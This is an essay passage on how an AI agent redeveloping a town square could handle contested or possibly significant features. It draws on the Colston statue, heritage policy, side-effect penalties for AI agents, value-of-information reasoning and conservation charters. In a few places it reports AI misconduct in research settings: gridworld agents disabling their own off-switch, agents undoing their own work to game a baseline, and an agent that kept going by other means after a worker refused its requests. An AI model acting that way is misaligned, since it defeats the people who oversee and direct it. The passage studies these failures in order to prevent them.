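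The 16% of Bristol respondents who opposed a museum also disagreed among themselves. In the sample of comments, nearly three-quarters of the opponents wanted the statue back on its plinth, and about a quarter wanted it destroyed, stored out of sight or returned to the harbour. An agent that recorded them all as "against the museum" would have grouped together people with opposite wishes.

The comments also show people giving the damaged statue new meaning. Those who wanted it left damaged outnumbered those who wanted it restored by almost five to one. "I think the graffiti has just as much history as the statue," one respondent wrote. Research in May 2020 could not have found that preference, because the graffiti was not there yet. An agent that treated the paint as ordinary vandalism and cleaned it off would have destroyed something many people had come to value.

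The Commission recommended adding the statue to the city's museum collection in its damaged state and exhibiting it lying down. It wanted the empty plinth to stay, with its original plaques and a new one explaining when and why the statue went up and came down. The Commission left the decision to elected officials, and its recommendations then needed approval from the council's cabinet, according to Bristol City Council's *Edward Colston statue exhibition and survey*. The statue has been on permanent display at M Shed since 2024.

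The survey took place after the toppling, so its results could not count as consent. Many of those who wanted the statue back objected mainly to how it had come down, and some proposed putting it back so that the city could vote on removing it. The Commission concluded that Britain lacked a clear democratic process for removing statues and urgently needed one.

### England's "retain and explain" policy

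The UK government responded with a general presumption against removal. Under rules announced in *New legal protection for England's heritage* (2021), anyone who wants to remove a historic statue, listed or not, needs listed building consent or planning permission. If a council intends to allow a removal but Historic England, the government's heritage adviser, objects, a minister can make the final decision.

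The UK government's *Guidance for custodians on how to deal with commemorative heritage assets* (2023) gives detailed instructions for the custodian of a monument, meaning its owner or guardian. The custodian first judges whether a call for removal is credible and comes from people with some standing in the matter. If so, the custodian researches the monument's history, commissions more research if necessary, and consults the public. The consultation starts from the presumption that the monument will stay, and may cover relocation only in "rare and exceptional cases". The custodian then decides, and may add an explanation or leave the monument as it is.

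The policy's defenders think that removal destroys a means of understanding the past. Historic England argues in its *Checklist to Help Local Authorities Deal with Contested Heritage Listed Building Decisions* that without listed statues and memorials, the story they represent is lost. It also reminds custodians that nobody can consult past or future generations. Oliver Dowden, then culture secretary, was more combative, and is quoted in The Conversation's *Statues* as wanting to defend British history from a "noisy minority of activists".

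The historian David Olusoga said the guidance repeated two falsehoods, The Art Newspaper (2023) reported. The first was that people had approved of these men in their own time and only modern attitudes had changed. The second was that statues teach difficult history, and he asked which statue does so. He did not rule out retaining and explaining altogether.

Explanation works best when people lack information. A resident who has never heard of the Royal African Company may learn a good deal from a plaque, but someone who objects to a statue honouring a slave trader already knows what would be written on it. As one respondent in Bristol put it, "Statues are celebratory, museums are educational." To someone with that objection, the statue's height and position are part of its message, and a plaque at its foot changes neither.

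The guidance also reverses Kerr's order of assessing significance before setting policy, because the government has chosen the usual outcome before the custodian begins the assessment. The presumption protects monuments from hasty decisions during a public row, but it also favours whoever had the power to put them up.

The policy has outlasted the Conservative government that introduced it. Under Labour, policy HE11 of the UK government's *Draft National Planning Policy Framework* (2025) said that historic statues should stay in place "wherever possible", with an explanation where appropriate. The *National Planning Policy Framework consultation government response* (August 2026) says that HE11 became HE10 in the final version, and reports no change to the clause on statues. The final *National Planning Policy Framework* has since replaced the 2024 edition.

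### Averages, majorities, vetoes and referral

An agent might try to settle a dispute by working out how much each person would gain or lose and choosing the option with the best average. Suppose the town can either keep its statue on the plinth or move it to a museum. In the invented figures below, a positive number means a person is better off if the statue stays.

| Group | People | Effect on each person of keeping the statue | Group total |
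|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who mildly like the familiar view | 900 | +1 | +900 |
| Admirers of the man | 80 | +5 | +400 |
| Families whose ancestors he wronged | 20 | −40 | −800 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | +0.5 on average | +500 |

The average favours keeping the statue. An agent that reported only "+0.5" would suggest to the council that people were mildly satisfied overall, although 20 people would lose far more than anyone else would gain.

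Averaging takes strength of feeling into account. If each of the 20 lost more than 65, the museum would come out ahead on average. But nobody has a unit for comparing one person's grief with another's fondness for a view, so the choice between the options may rest on a number the agent has made up. A survey with a fixed scale is worse, because it limits how much loss people can report. On a scale from −2 to +2, the families could answer only −2 each, however much they minded. If the other residents answered +1 and the admirers +2, the average would be about +1.0 and would barely reflect the families' loss.

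The small group could also be the people who want to keep the statue. If it commemorated a local regiment, a mild preference for open space among 900 passers-by could outweigh the wishes of 20 surviving relatives in the same way.

Under majority rule, the statue in the example stays by 980 votes to 20. Everyone can understand a vote and check the count, and voting suits choices that nobody minds losing very much, such as the colour of new lamps. But it ignores strength of feeling, and somebody must first decide who may vote. In the Bristol survey, majorities of both residents and outsiders favoured the museum, but in a closer dispute the choice of voters could determine the result.

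A veto for the people most attached to a feature would protect the 20 families, and it would work for the fountain, where the mourners care a great deal and most other people hardly at all. It fails when two groups care intensely about opposite outcomes. Just over 10% of Bristol respondents wanted Colston back on his plinth, and just under 5% wanted the statue destroyed, stored out of sight or put back in the harbour. If both groups had held a veto, no one could have got the outcome they wanted, including the large majority who preferred a museum. A stalemate leaves things as they are, which usually suits one side. A veto also rewards people for exaggerating their attachment, and it assumes that the group's members agree, but the mourners at the fountain don't.

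The remaining possibility is to refer the dispute to someone with legitimate authority to settle it, such as an elected council that has heard the parties and must give its reasons. Unlike a count of preferences, a decision-maker can look for an option that was not on the original list. Displaying the Colston statue on its back with the graffiti intact was neither restoration nor destruction, and many people on different sides could accept it.

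Referral also carries risks. The council that wrote the agent's brief may be a party to the dispute, for example if it wants the statue out of the way of a new crossing. Several bodies may share the authority to decide, as in England, where a statue's owner, the local planning authority and a minister can each have a say. A body can also leave a dispute undecided for years, which favours those who want things to stay as they are.

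When a feature is contested and its loss would be serious, referral is still the best of these methods for an agent. Votes and averages can inform the decision, and the objections of those with most to lose should carry special weight. But the agent has no mandate to choose who votes or to decide how much gain for one group would justify another group's loss. An elected council is at least accountable to the people who have to live with the result.

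### What the agent can properly do

The agent should start by accurately recording what the statue means to people and who holds each view. For every group, it should note what people say they would lose under each option, what they might accept instead, how it reached them and whom it failed to reach. It should report the groups separately before giving any total. It should also put more effort into reaching a small, hard-to-find group than the group's size alone would justify, because leaving that group out would barely change the overall percentage.

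An agent can record every view fairly and still treat some factual claims as sounder than others. If one party says the man never owned slaves and the ledgers show that he did, the agent should say so, and treat whether he deserves a statue as a separate question. The Bristol commission's draft plaque does this quite well. It states that the city put up the statue to celebrate a benefactor, that people later challenged the celebration because of his role in enslavement, and that protesters pulled the statue down. People who wanted the statue back and people who wanted it melted down could both accept that account as true.

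The agent must also avoid settling the dispute through its own actions. Removing the statue would do that, but smaller jobs can too. Cleaning off paint, planting a hedge in front of the inscription or installing a spotlight would each favour one side. Routing the new crossing through the plinth and then reporting that the statue has to move for technical reasons would also favour one side. Smith describes this kind of move, which turns a political conflict into a problem of site management.

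Leaving the statue alone also favours one side, because it stays in its place of honour until somebody decides. The agent should therefore tell the council who is worse off because of the delay and ask for a deadline for the decision. In the meantime, it can repair the paving and install the ramp, as long as neither job limits what can be done with the statue later.

Finally, the agent passes the matter to whoever has the authority to decide, along with the record and any options the parties have suggested. If the council is an interested party, the agent should say so in the record and identify the independent body, if there is one, that can review the decision. The agent then adds the decision and the reasons given for it to the record, and keeps the views of the people who lost. A later council may need those views if opinion changes, as Bristol's judgement of Colston did over 125 years.

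## Acting before the significance is known

Residents have told the agent about the dispute over the statue, so it knows to leave decisions about it to the council. It has had no such warning about most of the square. An iron ring in a wall might just be left over from when people tied up horses there, or a family might tie a ribbon to it every spring. The contractors arrive on Monday, so the agent may have to decide what to do with the ring before it finds out.

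AI researchers have designed safeguards for agents that cannot tell which changes matter. The best known penalise an agent for closing off possibilities. These penalties would give the ring and the bench some protection, but an agent in the square would also need rules for waiting, asking and trying things out.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

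total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is the baseline state it is compared with, d measures how far s falls short of s′, and β sets how much that shortfall counts. The penalty lets the agent break eggs to make an omelette if the reward is large enough, whereas a flat ban on irreversible changes would be simpler but would never allow it. The penalty still discourages the agent from walking through a vase, because saving a second or two cannot outweigh breaking it.

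To define d, Krakovna and colleagues first define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any course of action can achieve

N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, R is simply the chance of ever getting there, and if γ is lower, slow routes count for less. Relative reachability is then the average loss over all the states in the world:

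d(s; s′) = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

For every state y, the agent calculates how much harder y is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. It averages these losses and ignores any gains, so the penalty is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases.

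The choice of baseline, the state with which the present is compared, matters as much as the measure. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents that used the starting state as the baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry customer could not eat it. Comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive, but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell. Under some versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the world where the agent never acted. An agent rewarded for rescuing a plaque from a skip might return it to the skip for the same reason.

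Krakovna and colleagues avoid both faults by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, then simulating forwards to catch delayed harm. Taking down a gutter does no damage on the day, but the wall behind it may rot. With this baseline, relative reachability worked well in all three of their main test worlds. But the measure has to compare every state with every other, which is impossible in anything much larger than a gridworld.

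### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, track goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions. The agent does not pursue these, but it keeps account of how well it could. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward it could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and worked only on that goal afterwards. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses

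penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward, λ has the same role as β above, and the division cancels the units of the auxiliary goals.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and his co-authors used 30 random goals by default, though five were enough in their tests. They reason that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that stays able to achieve many arbitrary goals will often stay able to achieve the right one too. In five gridworlds, the full method finished the task or accepted shutdown without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt or blocking a pallet. AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes able to do more.

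*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent earned points for building or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that were not part of its reward. This time they used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration.

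| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns among few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns among many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A simpler penalty on any change to the starting cells prevented more damage than AUP in the second and third tasks, where little moved by itself. In the fourth, where the world kept changing, the agent trained with this simpler penalty wandered and usually received no reward. The AUP agent stopped moving when the researchers raised λ far enough.

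AUP measures what the agent could still achieve, and demolishing the fountain would hardly affect the agent's ability to pursue most goals of its own. The fountain matters because of what residents do there. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) comes a little closer to capturing this. It proposes rewarding an agent for leaving future tasks possible, and suggests that the agent could learn from people which tasks to consider. Holding the October gathering could be one of them, once somebody has told the agent about it.

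### Penalties for language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly tested language-model agents for side effects rather than training agents to avoid them. A few recent systems apply a penalty or a similar filter while the agent works.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from smaller models. Each smaller model rates every action the main agent is considering, and an action's penalty is the total difference between its ratings and those of a cautious default action. In a text adventure game, this cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with about the same reward. The system learns how cautious to be by raising λ after each violation and lowering it after safe actions. That suits a long game, but a town with only one fountain doesn't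 give the system repeated chances to learn. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is less suited to rare catastrophes.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for other agents, sometimes harming a team that was not present. Penalising harm to the absent team reduced the share of these favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of requests the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The mourners at the fountain are in a similar position to the absent team, except that the researchers knew who the absent team was and could measure the harm.

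Safety guarantees have a similar limit. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a filter that keeps the probability of an unsafe outcome below a chosen level, whichever language model controls the agent. The filter reduces the agent's situation to a few true-or-false facts that engineers select. If "the original bench still exists" is not one of them, the certificate does not cover the bench.

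### An exact replica of the bench

If the agent burns the worn bench and installs a perfect copy, down to the scratches and the wording of the plaque, the woman whose father used to sit there has still lost something. Whether relative reachability measures any loss depends on how the agent describes the square. The table assumes that γ is 1 and that the agent can always order a copy.

| Possible states in the description | Reachable if the agent leaves the bench alone | Reachable after it burns the bench | Penalty |
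|---|---|---|---|
| Bench; no bench | Both | Both | 0 |
| Original bench; copy; no bench | All three | The last two | 1/3 |

In the first description, the copy returns the square to its starting state, so the agent has nothing to count as damage. AUP has the same gap because its auxiliary goals assign rewards to states as the agent describes them. If the original and the copy have the same description, no goal can favour the original, so adding more random goals would not help.

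The second description adds only the bench's provenance. Because the two benches look alike, the agent has to get this from the council's accounts, the carpenter's invoice or the family rather than from a camera, and keep it on record as a fact about this particular bench.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if another action can exactly undo it, and compensable if nothing can undo it but a later action can leave the world in an acceptable state. Moving the bench across the square is reversible, while burning it and building a copy is at best compensable, and it is up to the people who valued the original whether the copy is acceptable. Environmental economists face a similar problem with forests. OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that a regrown forest may look just like the one farmers cleared but have different ecological features.

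### Protecting the cable as well

Provenance solves the replica problem but protects too much. The disused cable on the wall also has a history, which no future cable will share. If the agent records the provenance of everything, removing the cable carries the same penalty of 1/3 as burning the bench, even though the council asked for the cable to be removed.

Reachability penalties can treat necessary use as damage even when they take no account of provenance. Shah and colleagues tested relative reachability in a toy world where a robot had to put spare batteries into a train to keep it running. They found that the penalty counted using up a battery as damage. The robot succeeded only when the task reward explicitly included a running train and the penalty was small. When the reward left the train out, the robot let it stop.

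*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a worse case. An agent running a chemical plant can choose among several reactions and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may pick a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. In the square, an agent that measured its impact by the amount of material removed would prefer unscrewing the plaque to taking down forty metres of cable.

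Adjusting β or λ cannot fix this, because it raises the penalty for the plaque and the cable together. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from people. That would work, but the weights would amount to an assessment of significance, which the agent lacked. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans propose a more practical approach, treating a high penalty as a signal that the agent should ask a person. The agent would then stop at both the bench and the cable, and somebody could quickly tell it to go ahead with the cable.

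### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974) reached a related conclusion about wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They showed that when development is irreversible and its costs are uncertain, keeping the land undeveloped has an extra value if people may later learn what it is worth. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it arises even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

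The OECD explains it with a two-period example about a forest. This version uses the fountain and invented figures. Removing the fountain makes crossing easier, which is worth 6 this year and 6 next year. Keeping it is worth nothing this year. Next year the town will find out whether keeping it is worth 20 or nothing, with equal chances.

- Remove it now: 6 + 6 = 12
- Decide now to keep it for good: ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10
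- Wait, then keep it if it is worth 20 and remove it if not: ½ × 20 + ½ × 6 = 13

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares only the first two options and favours removing the fountain. Waiting is better than both, and its quasi-option value is 13 − 12 = 1. But waiting would be worse than immediate removal if the chance that the fountain is worth 20 were 0.3 instead of 0.5. Waiting would then bring 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 6 = 10.2, while immediate removal would still bring 12.

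The argument depends on the agent learning something in the meantime. If the agent waits from November to September and speaks to nobody, it will miss the October gathering and know no more than before. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Sometimes the work itself produces the information, as the dig under the Sydney car park did, and then the agent can learn more from a small, careful start than from waiting.

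Delay can also do irreversible damage. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. If water is getting into the fountain's stonework, frost may damage it during a year of study. The agent should then protect the stone with a removable cover while it studies the fountain.

Evidence on the size of quasi-option value is thin and mixed. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which this value mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. But in a survey of 158 people about a lake in Iowa, the value of being able to wait and learn came to more than 75% of what respondents would pay for cleaner water.

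### When to ask

Asking can supply in an afternoon what waiting might supply in a year. Suppose that replacing the bench brings a gain of 10, that destroying a significant bench costs 200, and that asking someone costs 1 in time and annoyance. Let p be the probability that the bench is significant. Leaving it alone is worth 0. Replacing it without asking is worth

10 − 200p

which is positive only if p is below 5%.

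If the agent asks someone who always knows the answer, it will replace the bench only when the bench is insignificant, which has probability 1 − p. Asking is therefore worth

10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p

Asking is better than replacing the bench without asking if 9 − 10p > 10 − 200p, so 190p > 1 and p > 0.53%. It is better than leaving the bench alone if 9 − 10p > 0, so p < 90%. Asking is therefore the best option when p is between about 0.5% and 90%.

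Now suppose that the person recognises only half of the significant benches but never raises a false alarm. The agent leaves the bench alone with probability p/2 and replaces it otherwise. With probability p/2 it destroys a significant bench. Asking is worth

10(1 − p/2) − 200(p/2) − 1 = 9 − 105p

This is better than replacing the bench without asking if 95p > 1, which means p > 1.05%, and better than leaving it alone only if 105p < 9, which means p < 8.57%. The range in which it is the best option has therefore shrunk to between about 1.1% and 8.6%. Above that range, leaving the bench alone is best.

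| p | Replace without asking | Leave alone | Ask someone who always knows | Ask someone who misses half, and replace after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | **9.4** | 0 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| 3% | 4.0 | 0 | **8.7** | 5.9 |
| 20% | −30.0 | 0 | **7.0** | −12.0 |
| 95% | −180.0 | **0** | −0.5 | −90.8 |

If the initial chance that the bench matters is 20%, a "no" from the unreliable person would lower it only to 11%. Replacement is worthwhile only below 5%, so the agent should not ask, because no answer from this person could justify replacing the bench.

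An agent with a reliable informant does not need a precise estimate of p, because asking is right over nearly the whole range. It also does not need an exact figure for the loss, which nobody has. If the true loss were 2,000 instead of 200, asking the reliable person would be best when p is between 0.05% and 90%. But the range where it is worth asking the person who misses half would shrink to between about 0.1% and 0.9%.

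*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of calculation into a rule for language-model agents. The agent estimates how much better it could expect to do after hearing the answer to a question than by acting now, and asks only if that gain is greater than the penalty for asking. For the bench at 3%, the best it can do now is 4, and a reliable answer would raise that to 9.7 before the penalty is subtracted. The gain of 5.7 is greater than the penalty of 1, so the agent asks. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

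In this method, the language model itself supplies the probabilities and simulates the user's possible answers. If it leaves out the possibility that a bench might be a memorial, it will calculate that asking has no value. The low threshold of 0.5% helps because the agent would have to be more than 99% sure that nobody minds before replacing the bench without asking, and a photograph can hardly justify that much confidence.

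### Whom to ask

The officer who manages a town's street furniture can be an unreliable source on whether an old bench matters to anyone. The officer has the authority to approve a new bench but may never have sat on the old one. If the officer says "no", the answer is honest and sounds official, so an agent could easily trust it even when it is wrong.

An overcautious informant does much less harm. Suppose a long-standing resident recognises every significant bench but also speaks up for half of the insignificant ones. Asking that person is worth 5(1 − p) − 1, which makes it the best choice when p is between about 3% and 80%. At p = 20%, the agent should therefore consult the resident and not the officer.

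A second opinion helps if the two people know different things. If each independently misses half of the significant benches, together they miss a quarter. Even if asking both takes twice the effort, it is better than leaving the bench alone when the chance that the bench is significant is below about 14%, compared with 8.6% for asking one person. Two colleagues from the same office probably miss the same things, so the second adds almost nothing. Asking the gardener, the family named on the plaque and the café owner across the road is more useful than asking three officials.

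The wording of the question matters too. People may give only a practical answer to "Does anybody need this bench?", whereas "Would anybody miss this bench if we put a new one here?" gives them a reason to mention a personal connection to the bench, such as a father it reminds them of.

### Too many questions

The square may contain two hundred features, and an agent that asked about each would soon get careless answers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on people's files. In 80 of them, users had approved everything automatically, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

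People may also review less carefully the longer they do it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers of code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. Some of that may be well-earned trust, but the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments, which looks more like habit.

As informants tire, each question causes a greater loss, c. If the informant is reliable, asking is best when p is between c/190 and 1 − c/10. That range is 2.6% to 50% when c is 5, and it disappears when c reaches 9.5. Tired informants also miss more, which the earlier figures show is worse.

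The agent can save its questions for changes it could not undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 software tools into five levels of reversibility and built a guard that uses these levels to decide when to ask for approval. The guard stopped the relevant action in all 29 recorded runs where an attack had succeeded, while a rule that only distinguished reading from writing stopped it in 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard asked for nine more approvals than that rule.

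*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another option, which is to have people approve a whole plan instead of every step. The council could then approve two hundred changes in one sitting, but it could miss the bench if that were on line 140. The agent should list irreversible changes first and describe each by its effect, such as "destroys the bench with the plaque", instead of by a job number.

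The agent should also apply an answer to more than the exact action it asked about. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software worker described refusing several requests from an agent, which then continued by other means. If the family says no to removing the bench, the agent should not assume it may box the bench in behind a new planter instead.

### Trial changes

Sometimes the easiest way to find out whether people would miss something is to remove it temporarily. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that weighs asking now against acting and letting the user correct it. When corrections were easy, it calculated that asking first often had no benefit. On household tasks where it could not rely on later corrections, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with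 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

The agent could store the bench in the council's depot for two months and leave a notice with a telephone number in its place. People who would never answer a consultation may ring up about a missing bench. For the fountain, the agent could mark the proposed crossing with paint or cones and see who has trouble with it. This trial has to include October, or it will miss the people who matter most.

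A trial works only if the agent can restore the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files and databases show that recovery depends on what somebody saved beforehand and on what has changed since. If the agent renames the history society's files, it needs a list of the old names to undo the change. If members then edit the renamed files, restoring last month's copies would wipe out their work. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory provided any way to roll back an agent's actions, and fewer still could reverse effects outside the agent's own memory.

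Physical trials can also do lasting harm. Old joints can break in transit, and assessors in Fremantle marked down the Taylor fountain's authenticity partly because it had once been moved. The agent should move as little as possible and record how the parts fit together. If nobody calls about the notice for two months, the agent has some evidence that few people mind, but that evidence is weak if the notice blew away in the first week.

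### Recording before removal

When something has to be removed, the agent should record it first. For the bench, the record should include measurements, photographs from every side including underneath, the exact position and orientation, a sample of the wood and paint, the repair history, and interviews with the people who use it. For a file, it should include the name, folder, dates and neighbouring files as well as the contents.

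A good record saves the inscription and the appearance, and it may let a later carpenter build an accurate copy, but it does not let her sit where her father sat. It also cannot be used to answer questions that nobody thought of at the time, such as what a future laboratory might have learned from the layers of paint. Its maker must also choose what to include, and an agent that does not know why a thing matters may well photograph the ironwork and miss the worn patch on the left arm.

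Recording does little to justify removal. Suppose that a record costs 0.5 and preserves a fifth of what people would otherwise lose, so that the loss falls from 200 to 160. If p is the probability that the old bench is significant, replacing it after recording it is worth 9.5 − 160p. This is positive up to p = 5.9%, compared with 5% without the record. Keeping the old bench in a dry store would preserve far more, since the town could bring it back. In the archive, the agent can nearly always keep what it removes, because storing eleven scans of a photograph costs almost nothing and it can move ten of them to a separate folder without deleting any.

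## Choosing between keeping, repairing and replacing

Once the agent knows what matters about a feature, it has to choose a treatment. Everyday words for the options are vague. A contractor who offers to "restore" the bench might mean tightening four screws or stripping it to bare wood. Conservators use narrower terms, and the Burra Charter defines five of them.

### Five kinds of intervention

The table gives the definitions that Australia ICOMOS adopted, the conditions it attaches to each treatment, and what each could mean for the bench.

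| Treatment | Definition | When it is appropriate | On the bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Continuous protective care | Whenever significant fabric needs it | Washing and oiling the slats |
| Preservation | Keeping a place in its existing state and slowing its decay | When the present condition is itself evidence, or when nobody knows enough to do more | Treating the wood against rot but leaving the arms worn |
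| Restoration | Returning a place to a known earlier state without new material | Only with sufficient evidence of that earlier state | Screwing a fallen slat back on |
| Reconstruction | Returning a place to a known earlier state with new material | When damage or alteration has left the place incomplete, and the evidence is sufficient to reproduce what was there | Making a new slat to replace a rotten one |
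| Adaptation | Changing a place to suit a present or proposed use | When the effect on significance is minimal, and after considering alternatives | Raising the seat so that it is easier to stand up from |

Maintenance and preservation are both ways of keeping what is there. What most people call repair is restoration if it adds no new material and reconstruction if it does. Australia ICOMOS would call putting in a bench of a different design "new work" rather than any of these, and wants people to be able to recognise it as new.

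The general rule is to change "as much as necessary but as little as possible". Australia ICOMOS counts making a place usable as necessary, which an agent could easily overlook if it remembered only the second half of the rule. The table's order is only a rough guide to how much each treatment disturbs. For example, a ramp that rests against the steps is an adaptation, but it may disturb less old stone than reconstructing one step would.

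When the agent has too little evidence to decide, the default is to preserve what is there. If it still doesn't know why there is an iron ring in the wall, it can treat the rust and leave the ring where it is.

### The quarrel over restoration

These definitions are cautious because nineteenth-century architects did a lot of damage in the name of restoration. The French architect Eugène Viollet-le-Duc described their approach most boldly in his dictionary of French architecture. He wrote in 1866 that to restore a building is to return it to "a condition of completeness" that may never have existed at any one time. He thought the architect should work out the logic of the original design and finish it, even where the medieval builders had not.

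Builders took down the medieval spire of Notre-Dame in Paris in the late eighteenth century. In 1859, Viollet-le-Duc replaced it with a taller one of his own design.

John Ruskin, the English critic, had already attacked this approach in *The Seven Lamps of Architecture* (1849). He thought a building's life came from the hands of its makers, so a later mason who recut the surface destroyed what was valuable and replaced it with a forgery. He recommended constant care instead, with visible props if necessary: "better a crutch than a lost limb". He accepted that even a well-kept building would eventually fall down.

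In 1877 the designer William Morris turned this into a campaign. Alarmed by plans to restore Tewkesbury Abbey, he helped to found the Society for the Protection of Ancient Buildings and wrote its manifesto. In it he urged owners to "stave off decay by daily care", and to prop a dangerous wall or mend a leaking roof without disguising the repair. If an old building no longer suited its use, they should build another rather than alter it.

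Ruskin and Morris were right that a restorer's guess can permanently destroy evidence. An agent could repeat Viollet-le-Duc's mistake quickly, because an image model can easily produce a plausible picture of a complete fountain from a damaged one. But Morris's advice to build elsewhere is little use when someone can't get up the steps in a town square, because those steps need to change.

After Notre-Dame's spire burned in 2019, the French government considered a contemporary design, then chose to rebuild Viollet-le-Duc's. His spire was not faithful to the medieval cathedral, but after 160 years it had a history of its own and Parisians knew it as part of the building. This is a good reason not to remove later additions from a building just because they are later.

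### Repair before replacement

Viollet-le-Duc cared most about the monument as a work of art, and Ruskin about the evidence of its makers' hands. *The Venice Charter*, which an international congress of conservators drafted in 1964, combines these concerns and aims to safeguard monuments "no less as works of art than as historical evidence".

The charter's detailed rules mostly support Ruskin's view. Under Article 9, restoration must stop where conjecture begins. Article 11 protects valid contributions from every period and rejects unity of style as a goal. Article 12 permits replacement of missing parts if the new parts fit harmoniously with the whole and remain distinguishable from the original.

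The US Secretary of the Interior's Standards, which the National Park Service applies to historic buildings, put repair before replacement. There are separate standards for preservation, rehabilitation, restoration and reconstruction. The rehabilitation standards cover most buildings that people still use, and the sixth requires owners to repair deteriorated historic features rather than replace them. If a distinctive feature is too deteriorated to repair, owners may replace it with one that matches the old in design, colour, texture and, where possible, material. To replace a missing feature, they need documentary or physical evidence of what it looked like.

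A carpenter can satisfy both the American rule, that a repair should match the original, and the international rule, that it should be visibly different. A new slat can have the same timber, width and profile as its neighbours and carry the year of the repair on its underside. Australia ICOMOS similarly says that reconstruction should be identifiable "on close inspection".

Deterioration is the usual justification for replacement under these rules. An agent does not yet have a reason to replace a bench that is merely worn, old-fashioned or more expensive to maintain than a new model. It should first establish which parts have failed, since a bench with two rotten slats needs only those slats replaced.

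### Where the value lies

The rules so far assume that most of an object's value lies in its original material, which is often true. But people can also value an object for its form, its use, the craft that produces it or its associations, and what needs to be preserved depends on why they value it.

| Where the value lies | What has to survive | What may change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | The original material and the marks on it | Very little | The window sill that station masters wore down at Grandchester |
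| Form | Shape, colour and proportions | The material, if the copy is accurate | The giant face at Luna Park |
| Use | The activity and whatever it needs | Parts that the activity does not involve | The October gathering |
| Craft | The skill and the occasions for practising it | Any single product of that skill | The Ise Shrine |
| Association | The connection with a person or event | Whatever does not carry that connection | The bench where someone's father sat |

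Mackay explains in his essay for Getty that by the 1990s some structures at Luna Park were unsound and contained asbestos cement, so builders completely reconstructed the main buildings, following known earlier designs and colour schemes. The face had no single original state to restore, because its makers had used chicken wire, plaster and papier-mâché, and it had changed slightly with every round of maintenance. The park's conservation plan also allows new rides, since without them the park would lose its visitors and with them the use that people value.

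At the Ise Shrine in central Japan, replacing the buildings is itself the tradition. About every 20 years, carpenters build new wooden sanctuaries on a plot beside the old ones. Priests transfer the sacred objects at night, and workers then take the old buildings apart. The first rebuilding took place in 690. Civil wars interrupted the cycle for more than a century, but it resumed. The 62nd rebuilding finished in 2013, and the next is due in 2033.

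The shrine is rebuilt every 20 years, so a carpenter can learn at one rebuilding and direct work at the next. If an agent told to cut costs recommended a preservative that made the timber last for 80 years, the shrine would skip three rebuildings, and nobody who had worked on the last one would be left to teach the carpenters at the next.

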